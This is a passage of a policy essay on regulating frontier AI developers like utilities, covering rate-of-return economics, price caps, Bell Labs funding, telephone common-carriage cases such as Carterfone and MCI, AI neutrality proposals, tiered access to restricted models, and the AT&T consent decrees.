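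The 10% return may also be too low. Hope had what its commission called "protected established markets", and good gas bonds paid only about 3%. Investors in a frontier developer face the risk that a better model will appear within months. If they demanded 20%, the return would rise to $12 billion and the price to $1.14, the same price as if the company had hired all the safety staff.

### Why a regulated company buys too much equipment

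The reward for buying chips is an example of the Averch-Johnson effect. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) modelled a profit-maximising monopoly with a limit on its rate of return, and applied the model to American telephone and telegraph companies.

Let K be the company's capital, L its labour, w the wage, r the cost of capital and R its revenue. Its profit, after paying investors the return they require, is

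π = R − wL − rK

The regulator limits the return on capital to s, which is higher than r:

(R − wL) / K ≤ s

When the company reaches the limit, R − wL equals sK, and its profit becomes

π = (s − r)K

If a regulator allows a 10% annual return and the company's cost of capital is 8%, each extra $1 billion of capital raises the company's permitted profit, after the cost of capital, by $20 million a year.

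To find out how much capital the company will choose, one maximises R − wL − rK − λ(R − wL − sK). The multiplier λ measures how tightly the limit binds, and lies between 0 and 1. Setting the derivatives with respect to labour and capital to zero gives

R_L = w

R_K = r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

Here R_L is the revenue from one more unit of labour and R_K is the revenue from one more unit of capital. The company hires workers until the last one brings in just enough revenue to cover their wage, as any company would, but R_K is less than r. If λ is 0.5, the company will buy equipment that earns 6% with money that costs 8%, because the purchase lets it keep more of the profit from the rest of the business. It could produce the same output more cheaply with less equipment and more labour.

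*The Averch-Johnson Effect*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that in the model, moving the allowed return (s) closer to the cost of capital (r) makes the distortion worse, because a tighter limit forces the company further from its preferred choice. When s equals r, the company earns no extra profit whatever it does, so it has no reason to control its costs. It might also resort to gold plating, which means buying overpriced or useless equipment so that a monopoly price looks like a modest return. Audits and regulatory lag are the usual defences.

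Averch and Johnson also found that a regulated company may gain by entering another regulated market at a loss, because its equipment there enlarges its rate base. It can then drive out rivals whose costs are lower than its own.

The empirical tests are harder to interpret than the theory. *An Empirical Test of Regulatory Effects* (1975) found that in electric power, lower allowed returns went with higher costs and a larger share of costs going to capital, as the model predicts. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis studied American electricity and gas rate cases from the past four decades. When the allowed return on shareholders' money rose by one percentage point relative to its cost, utilities' capital rose by 3–4%. They present this as possible evidence for the Averch-Johnson effect, but Lyon and Wilson point out that in the original model a higher allowed return leads to less investment, because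 the company can raise its price and sell less. The results probably differ from the model because commissions set a utility's price directly, so the utility cannot easily restrict its sales, and a higher return makes each new asset more profitable.

Excessive returns may cost customers more than overinvestment does. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis estimate that they have cost American customers about $7 billion a year, mostly directly rather than through extra equipment. Commissions allowed shareholders one to five percentage points more than standard financial models would justify. Utilities asked for new rates promptly when capital became more expensive and delayed their next case when it became cheaper. Commissions also tended to round returns to whole numbers, although a fraction of a percentage point can cost customers millions.

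### Whether commissions lowered prices

Until 1962, most economists assumed that utility commissions kept prices well below the monopoly level. George Stigler and Claire Friedland were the first to test this statistically. About a third of the states did not yet regulate electricity companies in the early 1920s, so Stigler and Friedland compared prices in states with and without regulation. They allowed for differences in income, urbanisation, fuel prices and the share of power from cheap hydroelectric plants. Regulated prices were less than 5% lower, and the difference could easily have been due to chance.

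Stigler and Friedland's figure was wrong because they had entered the variable for regulation as 10 instead of 1 and used the wrong kind of logarithm, as the economist Sam Peltzman explains in *How George Stigler Changed the Analysis of Regulation* (Chicago Booth Review, 1993). After correction, their data implied that regulation lowered prices by about a fourth and raised output by more than half. The result was still statistically weak, so it does not prove that regulation worked, but it no longer supports the famous conclusion that regulation made almost no difference.

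The comparison was also weak because companies in the "unregulated" states usually operated under contracts with city governments, so the study compared regulation by state commissions with regulation by city governments. Lyon and Wilson describe later research by Gregg Jarrell, who found that electricity prices fell more slowly in states that set up commissions early. This could mean that companies had captured the commissions, or that corrupt city governments had frightened investors away and companies needed higher prices to expand.

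Lyon and Wilson tested these explanations with data from 1902 to 1937. If the commissions had reassured investors, companies should have built more generating capacity. Instead, investment fell substantially with the switch to state regulation. This is fairly good evidence of capture, because a protected monopoly would sell less at a higher price and so need less capacity.

Stigler offered an explanation of capture in 1971. A utility has a great deal at stake in a commission's decisions and can afford to influence them, while each household would save so little that it has no reason to follow the case. AI prices might attract more opposition because developers' customers include large businesses with their own lawyers. But those businesses would mostly argue for low prices, and nobody in particular would argue for safety on behalf of households.

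### Price caps

A price cap avoids some of these problems by regulating the price without tying it to the company's capital. The regulator sets a starting price and lets it rise each year by the rate of inflation minus a fixed percentage, X:

next year's price ≤ this year's price × (1 + inflation − X)

A price cap lets a company raise its prices each year by no more than inflation minus X, where X is the efficiency gain the regulator expects. With inflation at 3% and X at 5%, a price of $1.00 could be no higher than $0.98 a year later. If the company cuts its costs faster than that, it keeps the difference until the regulator resets the cap. Britain adopted this method for British Telecom in 1984, and the Federal Communications Commission applied it to AT&T's long-distance prices in 1989.

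Under a price cap, buying useless equipment reduces the company's profit. The company also has more reason to charge extra at busy hours, because doing so reduces the amount of equipment it needs. American utilities made little use of such pricing under rate-of-return regulation, and *The Averch-Johnson Effect* says price caps began to change that.

The main danger of a cap is that quality will fall. A telephone company can save money by repairing lines more slowly, and the cap stays the same even though customers wait longer. Regulators can add service standards, such as a maximum time for repairs, with fines or refunds for missing them, but these protect only the aspects of quality that regulators think to measure. An AI company could save money by reducing the time its model spends on each problem or by cutting back the systems that monitor for misuse. Customers probably wouldn't notice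 the cuts to monitoring, though they might notice the model spending less time on their problems.

### How telephone customers paid for Bell Labs

The strongest argument for rate regulation may be that it paid for Bell Labs, which AT&T owned jointly with its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. AT&T wholly owned all but four of the 23 local operating companies in its system, according to a California Public Utilities Commission (1979) decision on the charges for Bell Labs' research. Early in the twentieth century, AT&T decided to centralise research and some other services, which the operating companies paid for under an agreement called the licence contract.

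When a commission accepted the licence fee as an operating cost, subscribers paid it through their telephone bills. They also paid less directly for the development of new equipment, because Western Electric included that cost in the prices it charged the operating companies, and the equipment then entered their rate bases. Since AT&T owned both the seller and the buyers, commissions had to decide for themselves whether the charges were fair. Google would present the same problem, because it designs chips for its own data centres.

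By 1982 Bell Labs employed more than 25,000 people, about 3,300 of them with doctorates, according to *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*. Its work went well beyond the transistor and its other famous inventions. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported that no other industrial laboratory could invest heavily in satellite communications when the technology was new and very risky. Steady income from telephone bills, which ended with the break-up of the Bell System in 1984, made such research much easier to sustain.

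Customers often waited a long time for the results. Butler (2010), in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money*, found that AT&T tended to delay new inventions so that it could earn an adequate return on them. The National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) adds that the Bell System never adopted some of the laboratory's innovations because it had little competition. Under the rate formula, old equipment also kept earning a return for as long as it stayed in the rate base, which gave AT&T another reason to wait. People who think AI is advancing too fast may see that delay as an advantage, but an AI company that delayed inventions to protect its investments, as AT&T did, might be just as slow to adopt a better safety method.

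Bell Labs also complicates the lesson of the hypothetical tariff. The licence fee earned no return, yet AT&T supported research on a huge scale for decades. Butler suggests that monopolies paid for basic research partly to be good corporate citizens. Research also led to new equipment, which did earn a return. A company may therefore spend generously on something that adds nothing to its rate base if customers cover the cost and the company has another reason to want it. The Bell Labs example doesn't settle whether secure profits would make an AI company want safety.

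### Rate cases for frontier AI

A rate case depends on next year being much like the test year. Knowledge Problem argues that the system works tolerably well when demand grows slowly and predictably. Demand for AI does not grow that way. If the hypothetical company sold twice as many tokens as it had forecast, the $1 price would bring in $86 billion instead of $43 billion. Some of the extra money would pay for electricity and more chips, but the commission would not know how much until it held another case.

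Prices can change even faster. The Federal Power Commission took almost four years to lower Hope's prices after the cities complained, and the Supreme Court did not uphold the cut until January 1944. Between April and August 2025, the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens. A price based on the previous year's costs would have been useless as a ceiling. A price cap would have worked little better, since hardly any regulator would have chosen a large enough X. By October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 cost $4, so a cap low enough to match the earlier fall might have kept a much better model off the market.

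Narechania and Sitaraman reject the claim that AI moves too fast to regulate. They argue that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable even as models improve, and that many of the harms do not depend on how good the models are. This is a reasonable argument for rules about ownership or favouritism, which can stay the same when a new model comes out. It supports price regulation less well, because prices depend on the costs and sales that change most.

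Chips would cause constant disputes about depreciation. If the hypothetical company's $60 billion of equipment lasts four years, customers pay $15 billion a year for it. If the commission assumes six years, they pay $10 billion, and the price starts about 12 cents lower. But if the chips are obsolete after four years, $20 billion is still unpaid. Either future customers pay for equipment that nobody uses, or shareholders take the loss and demand a higher return next time. Depreciation charges can also be too high. Before the commission regulated it, Hope had collected far more for depreciation than its equipment and gas fields had lost in value.

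Training raises a similar problem for the prudence review. A failed training run might be a sensible gamble or a foolish one, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone can tell in advance. If the commission refused to let developers charge customers for failed runs, developers would probably take fewer risks, as the owners of nuclear plants did. If it let them charge for every failure, customers would pay for a research programme that nobody had a financial reason to control.

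A token is also a poor unit for a tariff because a token from a small model is worth far less than one from a frontier model, whereas a kilowatt-hour is the same whichever power station produces it. A company could also obey the tariff and still charge more for an answer by making its model write more. A price per completed task would be fairer, but the commission would then have to decide when a task was complete.

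Rate cases work best for a monopoly, but several companies build frontier models. If a commission based each company's price on its own costs, the least efficient company could charge the most, and its customers would leave. Setting one price for every company would avoid that, but could bankrupt a company with higher costs and a better model.

The most serious safety objection is that a commission would encourage developers to own ever more computing power by letting them earn a return on it, at a time when many people worry about how quickly they are using it. The effect would also vary between developers for no good reason. Google owns its data centres, which would go into its rate base. Anthropic rents much of its computing, and rent normally counts as an operating cost, so Anthropic could increase its permitted profit by buying the same machines.

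Regulators could respond by letting safety costs earn a return as well. The *Hope* case provides a precedent. The company had treated the cost of drilling wells, which was mostly labour, the use of rigs and hauling, as an operating expense. In 1923 West Virginia's commission made it treat the cost as capital, because a well produces gas for years. Utility accountants can also spread certain expenses over later years, a practice that Deloitte's *Regulated utilities manual* (2012) lists under "regulatory cost deferrals".

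If the hypothetical company treated its $6 billion of safety spending as a four-year investment, the figures would match those for the chips. The permitted return would rise by $600 million, and the price to $1.05 instead of $1.14. With equal payments over four years, customers would pay $1.5 billion more in total, because they would owe a return on the unpaid balance each year.

This would remove the bias toward chips, but it would reward spending on safety whether or not the spending worked, so a company could overspend on its safety programme as easily as on its data centres. The company would also have a reason to label as much as possible "safety". The commission would find it hard to object, since training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. Some safety work also doesn't last the way a well does. A secure data centre or a good set of tests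 may be useful for years, but monitoring for misuse has to be done every day.

It would be better to let customers cover the cost of that kind of work without giving the company a return on it. Commissions already let some expenses pass into prices automatically between rate cases. They could do the same for an approved safety budget and make the company refund whatever it did not spend, so that it gained nothing by dismissing its safety staff. At the hypothetical company's volume, a charge of five cents per million tokens would raise about $2.2 billion a year. The commission would still need experts to judge whether the money was buying useful work, and it would need access to the company's records. The Natural Gas Act let the Federal Power Commission demand accounts and investigate costs, and Congress could give an AI regulator the same powers without requiring it to set prices.

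## The duty to serve customers on equal terms

Price control does little for a customer whom a monopoly refuses to serve, or serves badly because it prefers someone else. Utility law deals with this by making the company a common carrier, which must serve everyone on just and non-discriminatory terms. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, trace a similar duty on English innkeepers back to at least the fourteenth century.

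The Communications Act of 1934 gave American telephone companies four duties. They had to serve anyone who made a reasonable request. They had to publish tariffs listing their prices and the rules customers had to follow. They could not discriminate unreasonably between customers who bought a similar service. And they had to connect with other carriers when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that this would benefit the public. Anyone could complain to the FCC, which could strike out a tariff or write a new one.

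### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

AT&T's tariffs banned other companies' equipment, even the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto the telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 had gone into use since 1921. When the Bell companies warned shops and customers that the tariffs prohibited the device, some distributors stopped selling it. The manufacturer complained to the FCC in December 1948.

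AT&T claimed the clumsy cup would leave more telephones off the hook, which the FCC dismissed as "largely conjectural". But it also found that the cup could make the speaker's voice up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted. The FCC decided this harmed the telephone system and rejected the complaint in December 1955, seven years after receiving it.

In *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit overturned a Federal Communications Commission decision that let AT&T forbid customers from attaching a cup-like privacy device to the telephone mouthpiece. AT&T accepted that customers could cup a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled the voice about as much as the device did, and either way only the two people on the line were affected. The court held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly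 detrimental".

The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm. AT&T rewrote its tariff but kept prohibiting other companies' devices, including the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone to a two-way radio. It let someone in an office talk to a worker on an oil rig. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 to dealers between 1959 and 1966.

AT&T argued that because it was responsible for the network, it needed absolute control over everything attached to it. It said outside equipment would divide the responsibility for faults, and that the makers of this equipment would resist any improvement to the network that made their products obsolete. The FCC rejected both arguments in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). AT&T could refuse devices that caused harm, set reasonable technical standards and revise them as the network improved,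 but it had not shown why it needed to ban harmless devices too. The FCC struck down the ban for all devices, not just the Carterfone, because otherwise every other inventor would have had to bring a separate case.

### Equipment registration

From January 1969, AT&T let customers attach their own equipment, but only through an adaptor leased from Bell. AT&T had reason for concern, since a badly made device could put too much voltage on the line. The government's witnesses later conceded that substandard equipment could harm the network.

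Much of the evidence about the adaptors appears in *United States v. American Tel. & Tel. Co* (1981), in which Judge Harold Greene of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the government's antitrust case before AT&T had presented its defence. The adaptors made competing equipment more expensive, often arrived late and sometimes did not fit. Identical machines needed no adaptor if Western Electric bought them and a Bell company installed them. Bell's engineers had drafted plans for certifying outside equipment by 1971, but the company opposed certification to "buy time" before it faced competition. Greene's findings were provisional, but the exemption for Bell's own purchases is hard to explain as a safety measure.

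State regulators took AT&T's side because they feared that lost equipment revenue would push up local telephone bills. In 1973 they published a study of 1,523 problems with customers' equipment and concluded that the equipment had made service worse, but the study lacked an adequate comparison. According to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*, the FCC examined the data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own.

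The FCC settled the matter with a registration programme announced in October 1975. Manufacturers could connect equipment directly if it met the technical criteria. The criteria and procedures filled 112 pages. Opponents appealed and lost in 1977. Bell had to register its own products as well. The government alleged that AT&T then asked the FCC to relax standards AT&T itself had proposed, which would suggest that the company was more willing to accept the risks once it had to pay for the precautions.

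### MCI's fight for connection

MCI needed access to the network itself. In 1963 its predecessor asked the FCC for permission to build a chain of microwave radio towers between Chicago and St Louis and lease private lines to businesses. The towers would be useless unless AT&T's local wires connected them to customers. The FCC approved the plan in 1969 and opened the market to similar companies in 1971, but its order was so vague that AT&T and MCI disagreed about which connections AT&T had to provide.

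According to the Seventh Circuit appeals court's ruling in *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983), AT&T negotiated with MCI from September 1972. In August 1973, without telling MCI, AT&T decided to file its terms with 49 state commissions, where MCI would have had to contest them separately. At the end of that year, a court ordered AT&T to make the connections, but a higher court reversed the order on 15 April 1974. The next day AT&T told its local companies to disconnect MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. A week later the FCC ordered AT&T to provide the connections, and AT&T complied within ten days.

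Network safety played only a small part in this dispute. AT&T mainly argued that the FCC had not authorised MCI's services. It also warned of "creamskimming". Vail had earlier made a similar complaint about competitors who wanted only the profitable part of the business. AT&T relied more on technical objections when it opposed satellite companies than when it opposed MCI, claiming that a signal might travel by satellite twice and produce delays and echoes. The evidence before Greene suggested that this would rarely happen.

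The Seventh Circuit applied a four-part test for an "essential facility". A monopolist must control the facility, a competitor must be unable to duplicate it in practice, the monopolist must have denied access, and access must be feasible. AT&T's local network met all four conditions, and the court found "no legitimate business or technical reason" for denying access.

In 1980 a jury awarded MCI $600 million against AT&T, which antitrust law tripled to $1.8 billion. The Seventh Circuit upheld only some of the jury's findings against AT&T and ordered a new trial on damages. The second jury awarded $37.7 million, or $113.1 million after tripling, the Los Angeles Times reported in *MCI's Damage Award Only $37.7 Million in AT&T Antitrust Case*. Even with connection to AT&T's network, competitors could not offer equal service. In 1981 their customers still had to dial 23 digits for a long-distance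 call, while AT&T's customers dialled 10 or 11. The decree that the Department of Justice obtained in 1982 required access "equal in type, quality, and price".

### Anthropic and Windsurf

AI developers have no general duty to serve customers on equal terms. In the spring of 2025, Windsurf, a start-up whose software writes and reviews code, had annualised revenue of $100 million and used a version of Anthropic's Claude as its default model. In early May, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models, and some frustrated users left for competing products.

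Anthropic said it wanted to save its capacity for lasting partnerships. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, added that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan point to Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, as another possible motive. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and another start-up bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered Claude models again.

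Anthropic's explanation was openly commercial, so there was no safety claim to test. Windsurf also had alternatives that MCI lacked. In 2025 Anthropic received 40% of business spending on direct access to models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. A court applying the four-part test would probably reject Windsurf's claim at the first step, because Anthropic was not a monopolist.

Ramzanali and Rajan reply that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which one developer after another holds a short but valuable lead. A coding company that loses access to Anthropic's model for six months while it is the best available may never win back its customers, even if a rival developer then overtakes Anthropic. This is a plausible reason to pass a new law, but calling such a short lead a monopoly under existing law would be a stretch.

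### A neutrality rule for AI developers

In their report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, Ramzanali and Rajan call on Congress to adopt a version of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favour some websites or services over others. Their model law borrows its main clause from the section of the Communications Act that forbade discrimination by telephone companies. Under the proposal, a developer could not make "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated customers" in its prices or practices. Practices include speed, usage limits, reliability and access to particular versions of a model. The developer's own applications, and those of companies in which it has invested, would also count as customers.

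The model law also bans some practices outright. A developer could not force customers to buy an unrelated product along with a model, give its affiliates priority access to scarce computing power, or charge customers for switching to a competitor. It could not use confidential information from a customer's application to compete with that application. It would have to publish its prices and its policies on service quality and on refusing service.

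Developers could still offer tiers of service at different prices, provided the differences were reasonable. Telephone regulators found reasonableness hard to judge. AT&T leased bundles of 60 private lines for $30 a mile each month and bundles of 240 for $85, so the larger customer paid about 35 cents per line per mile instead of 50. Competitors called the discount predatory, while large customers, including the federal government, complained that even the discounted price was too high.

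Ramzanali and Rajan write that this rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That seems too confident, because the phrase "similarly situated" does not settle whether Anthropic would have had to keep serving it. Anthropic could have argued that a company OpenAI was about to buy was not in the same situation as an independent one, because OpenAI might use Claude's answers to train its own models. A regulator might reply that Anthropic should have forbidden this in its contract and kept serving Windsurf.

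The draft's definition of a foundation model is also too broad. It could cover almost any AI program that uses statistics to turn inputs into outputs, including a small company's weather forecaster. The security exception is badly worded. Under it, nothing in the law requires a developer to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Taken literally, this excuses developers from preventing misuse, but the exception is plainly meant to let them refuse service to people who misuse their models.

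### The incentive to build

Opponents of such rules argue that companies will not build expensive infrastructure if they have to share it. Testimony published by the Department of Justice called forced sharing "especially damaging in industries requiring high cost, high risk infrastructure investments", and gave telecommunications as an example. Frontier AI also requires such investments. Internet providers have made the same argument against net neutrality for years, though Brookings' *AI makes the fight for net neutrality even more important* (2024) treats it as a worn-out lobbying argument.

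The argument is weaker against a neutrality rule than against price regulation, because a developer could still charge as much as it liked, provided similar customers paid the same. But cloud companies have invested billions in Anthropic and OpenAI, and some investors might put in less because the model law would stop the developers from giving them better access than other customers. A developer might also keep its best model for itself, since the proposal is aimed at developers that sell access and does not clearly require them to sell access to every model.

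Exclusion discourages investment too. When MCI could not get the connections it wanted and its revenue fell short, it postponed 15 of its 34 planned routes and dismissed almost a third of its staff. A start-up that might lose its main supplier on five days' notice will find it harder to raise money. The effect on investment seems a better reason to keep the rule narrow than to reject it, especially while developers remain free to set their prices.

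### Dangerous customers and restricted models

A more serious difficulty is that people expect a frontier developer to turn some customers away. In November 2026, Anthropic released its strongest public model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 uses the same model, but only organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

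Anthropic's two tiers would be hard to defend under a strict duty to serve every customer, but easier to defend under a ban on unreasonable discrimination between similar customers. If the model could help design a virus, a hospital laboratory with trained safety staff is not similar to an anonymous person with a credit card, even if both type the same question and offer the same price. The *Carterfone* decision also allowed different treatment according to the risk of harm. By that standard, the two tiers would be lawful as long as they separated customers according to that risk.

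Deciding who belongs in the upper tier is harder. If a developer admits a large security company but rejects a start-up that has equally good controls and competes with one of the developer's products, that should count as unlawful discrimination. The case is less clear if the developer rejects the start-up because it has no track record and vetting it would cost more than the contract is worth. A track record is some evidence of risk, but a rule that accepted this excuse would shut out most new companies. Letting applicants pay for their own vetting would be fairer, though large companies could still afford it more easily.

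Bell's adaptors suggest that one way to detect a false safety claim is to check whether the developer follows its own rule. If Anthropic sold a security product that ran on Mythos while equally careful competitors had to build theirs on Fable, the arrangement would look much like Bell's exemption for machines bought through Western Electric. By contrast, a developer that refuses a use to everyone, as Anthropic has tried to do with some military uses, is not discriminating between customers.

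The telephone precedent is less helpful on evidence of harm. An engineer can measure the voltage that a device puts on a line, and the device works the same way whoever owns it. The danger of an AI model depends partly on the customer's intent, which no technical standard can measure. The FCC could also let people connect their equipment and count the faults afterwards, but nobody would want to wait for the harm to occur when it could be an engineered disease.

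It therefore seems reasonable to require customers to show that they can be trusted with a short list of dangerous capabilities, and to require the developer to justify refusing them anything else.

### Who would decide, and how to appeal

Ramzanali and Rajan leave open how the duty would be enforced. Congress could give the job to the Federal Trade Commission, the FCC or a new agency, and could also let states and private companies sue. *Written Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (July 2026) supports equal treatment and calls for mandatory government testing of models before release. Those tests could supply the list of dangerous capabilities, so that developers could not write it to suit themselves.

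A separate scheme could register customers. A public body would set standards for security, staff checks and supervision, and any organisation that met them could apply for restricted models from any developer on equal terms. The body could leave some of the checking to others. In 2000 the FCC handed most of the work of setting standards and approving telephone equipment to private organisations, but it remained the "forum of last resort" for disputes, according to its *Common carrier services*.

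The registration rules also let a telephone company disconnect harmful equipment without warning if advance notice was not practicable and the action was reasonable, according to a section reprinted on ManualsLib. The company then had to notify the customer promptly, offer a chance to correct the problem and explain how to complain to the FCC.

An AI developer could follow much the same steps. It would immediately suspend a customer suspected of misuse, give a general reason, and defend the decision before a reviewer with the security clearance to see the evidence in private. The developer should not have to reveal exactly what triggered the suspension, because that would teach others how to avoid detection. The duty to publish refusal policies would need a similar limit.

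The reviewer would have to work much faster than the FCC did in the Hush-A-Phone case. The D.C. Circuit observed that Bell could sell its own equipment until the FCC stopped it, while competitors had to wait for permission, and that long delays made this more unfair. In a commercial dispute like Windsurf's, the law could require service to continue until the reviewer decided. In a safety dispute, service would stop, and the reviewer might have 30 days to confirm or reverse the suspension.

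Developers would then be tempted to present every dispute as a matter of safety, so the law would need a heavy penalty for doing so in bad faith. It would also have to impose that penalty quickly. The second jury did not set MCI's damages until 1985, eleven years after AT&T had disconnected MCI's customers.

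## How a consent decree is negotiated, supervised and ended

MCI complained for years about its links to AT&T's local network before the 1982 consent decree guaranteed equal connections. A decree can require almost anything the company will agree to, from licensing patents to selling subsidiaries, without Congress having to pass a law.

### From complaint to judgment

A federal antitrust case begins with a complaint, in which the Justice Department describes the conduct it considers illegal and asks for remedies. The two sides may start bargaining before the complaint or years after it. If they reach a deal, their lawyers draft a proposed judgment and ask the court to enter it.

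A company that accepts a consent decree avoids a trial that could last for years and end in its break-up, and it normally admits nothing. Admitting nothing is worth a lot of money, because customers and competitors can sue an antitrust offender for three times their losses. If the government wins at trial, these plaintiffs can use the judgment as prima facie evidence, which is sufficient proof unless the company rebuts it. They cannot use a consent decree this way if the court enters it before any witness has testified.

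A consent decree gives the government enforceable terms without the risk of losing at trial, and its lawyers can move on to other cases. But because a settlement produces no findings of fact, the public does not get a full account of what happened.

Until 1974, no statute gave the public a say in these settlements. The Tunney Act, passed that year, requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed judgment at least 60 days before it takes effect, and to explain the alleged violation, the remedy and the alternatives it considered. Anyone may comment, and the department must reply. The company must disclose its contacts with federal officials about the settlement, except those involving only its lawyers in the case and the Justice Department, where most of the bargaining takes place. A judge then decides whether the settlement is in the public interest.

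Judges have limited room to reject a proposed settlement. In 1995 Judge Stanley Sporkin rejected one with Microsoft, partly because it ignored practices that the complaint had not mentioned. The D.C. Circuit reversed his decision and held that a judge reviewing a settlement may not evaluate claims that the government left out of its complaint. The Tunney Act, which requires this review, covers only antitrust suits that the federal government brings in court. Settlements with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or with state attorneys general follow other rules.

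### Contempt, modification and expiry

Once a court enters the decree, a company that breaks it is disobeying a court order. Most decrees let the government inspect the company's records and interview its staff, and some add an outside monitor. If the government finds a breach, it asks the judge to hold the company in contempt. The judge can then impose fines that continue until the company complies, or punish it for deliberate disobedience.

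A court can hold a company in contempt only for violating a clear order. The 1995 Microsoft decree barred the company from making computer manufacturers take a second product to get Windows, but it allowed Microsoft to develop "integrated products". Two years later, the Justice Department asked for a contempt finding because Microsoft was making manufacturers take its web browser along with Windows 95. Microsoft replied that the two were one integrated product. The court found the phrase ambiguous and refused to hold the company in contempt. A decree that told an AI developer to monitor its models "adequately" would be just as hard to enforce.

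Courts usually approve changes to a decree that both sides want, provided the changes serve the public interest. If one side objects, the side seeking the change generally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. Many older decrees had no end date, and in 2018 the Justice Department found nearly 1,300 of them still in force and began asking courts to terminate them. Since 1979 the department has usually limited new decrees to about ten years.

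### How AT&T settled in 1956

The first AT&T decree came before the Tunney Act, and the two sides negotiated almost entirely in private. Watzinger and colleagues reconstruct the talks, largely from a later House investigation. In the suit filed on 14 January 1949, the government sought to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing manufacturers. It also sought to make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to anyone for a reasonable royalty.

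The Defense Department took AT&T's side. Bell Labs had helped develop Allied radar during the Second World War, and the Bell System ran the Sandia laboratories, which developed nuclear weapons. In early 1952, with the department's support, AT&T got the lawsuit frozen on the grounds that the Korean War effort needed the company.

After Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to resolve as many as possible quickly, according to History of Computer Communications. In private meetings, Justice Department staff suggested they might give up on separating Western Electric. The attorney general, Herbert Brownell, asked AT&T to propose concessions it could make with "no real injury". The secretary of defense, Charles Wilson,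 wrote to Brownell that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation".

AT&T presented its list of acceptable terms in May 1954 and submitted it in writing on 4 June. The only major term was that AT&T would license its patents for reasonable royalties, which the government had asked for in 1949. In December 1955 the Justice Department told AT&T that it was ready to consider a decree of the "general character" the company had suggested. The court entered the decree on 24 January 1956.

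| Issue | Government's demand, 1949 | AT&T's list, June 1954 | Decree, January 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Electric | Separate it from AT&T and split it into three | No separation | No separation |
| Equipment purchases | Competitive bidding, no exclusive contracts | No major change | No major change |
| Patents | Licences for reasonable royalties | Licences for reasonable royalties | Existing patents free, later ones for reasonable royalties |
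| Other businesses | No main demand | No major concession | Telecommunications only |

AT&T had to accept some terms it did not want. It had to license 7,820 existing patents without charge, except to General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with Bell. Broadcasting Telecasting reported at the time that companies taking a free licence had to license their own patents to AT&T for a reasonable fee. AT&T also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. These terms mattered a great deal to other industries, but Western Electric kept the captive customers that had prompted the suit.

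Barnes argued that confining Bell to a regulated market was enough to prevent excessive prices and stop it excluding other suppliers. This was a reasonable hope for telephone prices, which commissions controlled, but much less so for equipment, since the FCC had just sided with AT&T over the Hush-A-Phone. (Watzinger and colleagues call Barnes the presiding judge, but he became a judge only after the settlement.)

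Investors seem to have learned of the deal long before the public did. AT&T's shares outperformed the market by about 11% in early 1954. The sharpest rise, in March, coincided with a memorandum about a meeting between Brownell and the company's management. The decree had no visible effect on the price when it came two years later. The timing doesn't prove that anyone leaked the talks, but shareholders apparently thought before the decree that the danger of a break-up had passed.

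The antitrust subcommittee of the House of Representatives held hearings in the spring of 1958. The House Judiciary Committee's *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958), the record of those hearings, devotes more than 700 pages to AT&T. The committee's *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee*, published in January 1959, called the decree "devoid of merit" and ineffective, because AT&T still controlled Western Electric and bought exclusively from it. The subcommittee blamed Brownell's lack of determination and the Defense Department's lobbying. It had no power to reopen the judgment, which stayed in force for another 23 years.

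### Judge Greene's twelve years

The Defense Department again wanted a settlement in the second suit. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) describes how William Baxter, who ran the antitrust division under Ronald Reagan, resisted pressure from the department and the administration and promised to litigate "to the eyeballs". The trial began in 1981. After reviewing the government's evidence, Judge Greene refused to dismiss the case, which made a verdict against the company look likely. By the end of the year AT&T's directors had authorised negotiations, and on 8 January 1982 the company agreed to give up its local telephone companies.

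This time Congress could question the terms before they took effect. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Proposed Antitrust Settlement of U.S. v. A.T. & T* (1982) records hearings held less than three weeks after the announcement. The parties had filed the deal in New Jersey as a modification of the 1956 decree, but Greene insisted on a full Tunney Act review in Washington. After reading the public comments, he refused to approve the decree unless the parties made several changes, including letting the local companies keep the profitable Yellow Pages. AT&T and the government accepted the changes, and Greene entered the decree on 24 August.

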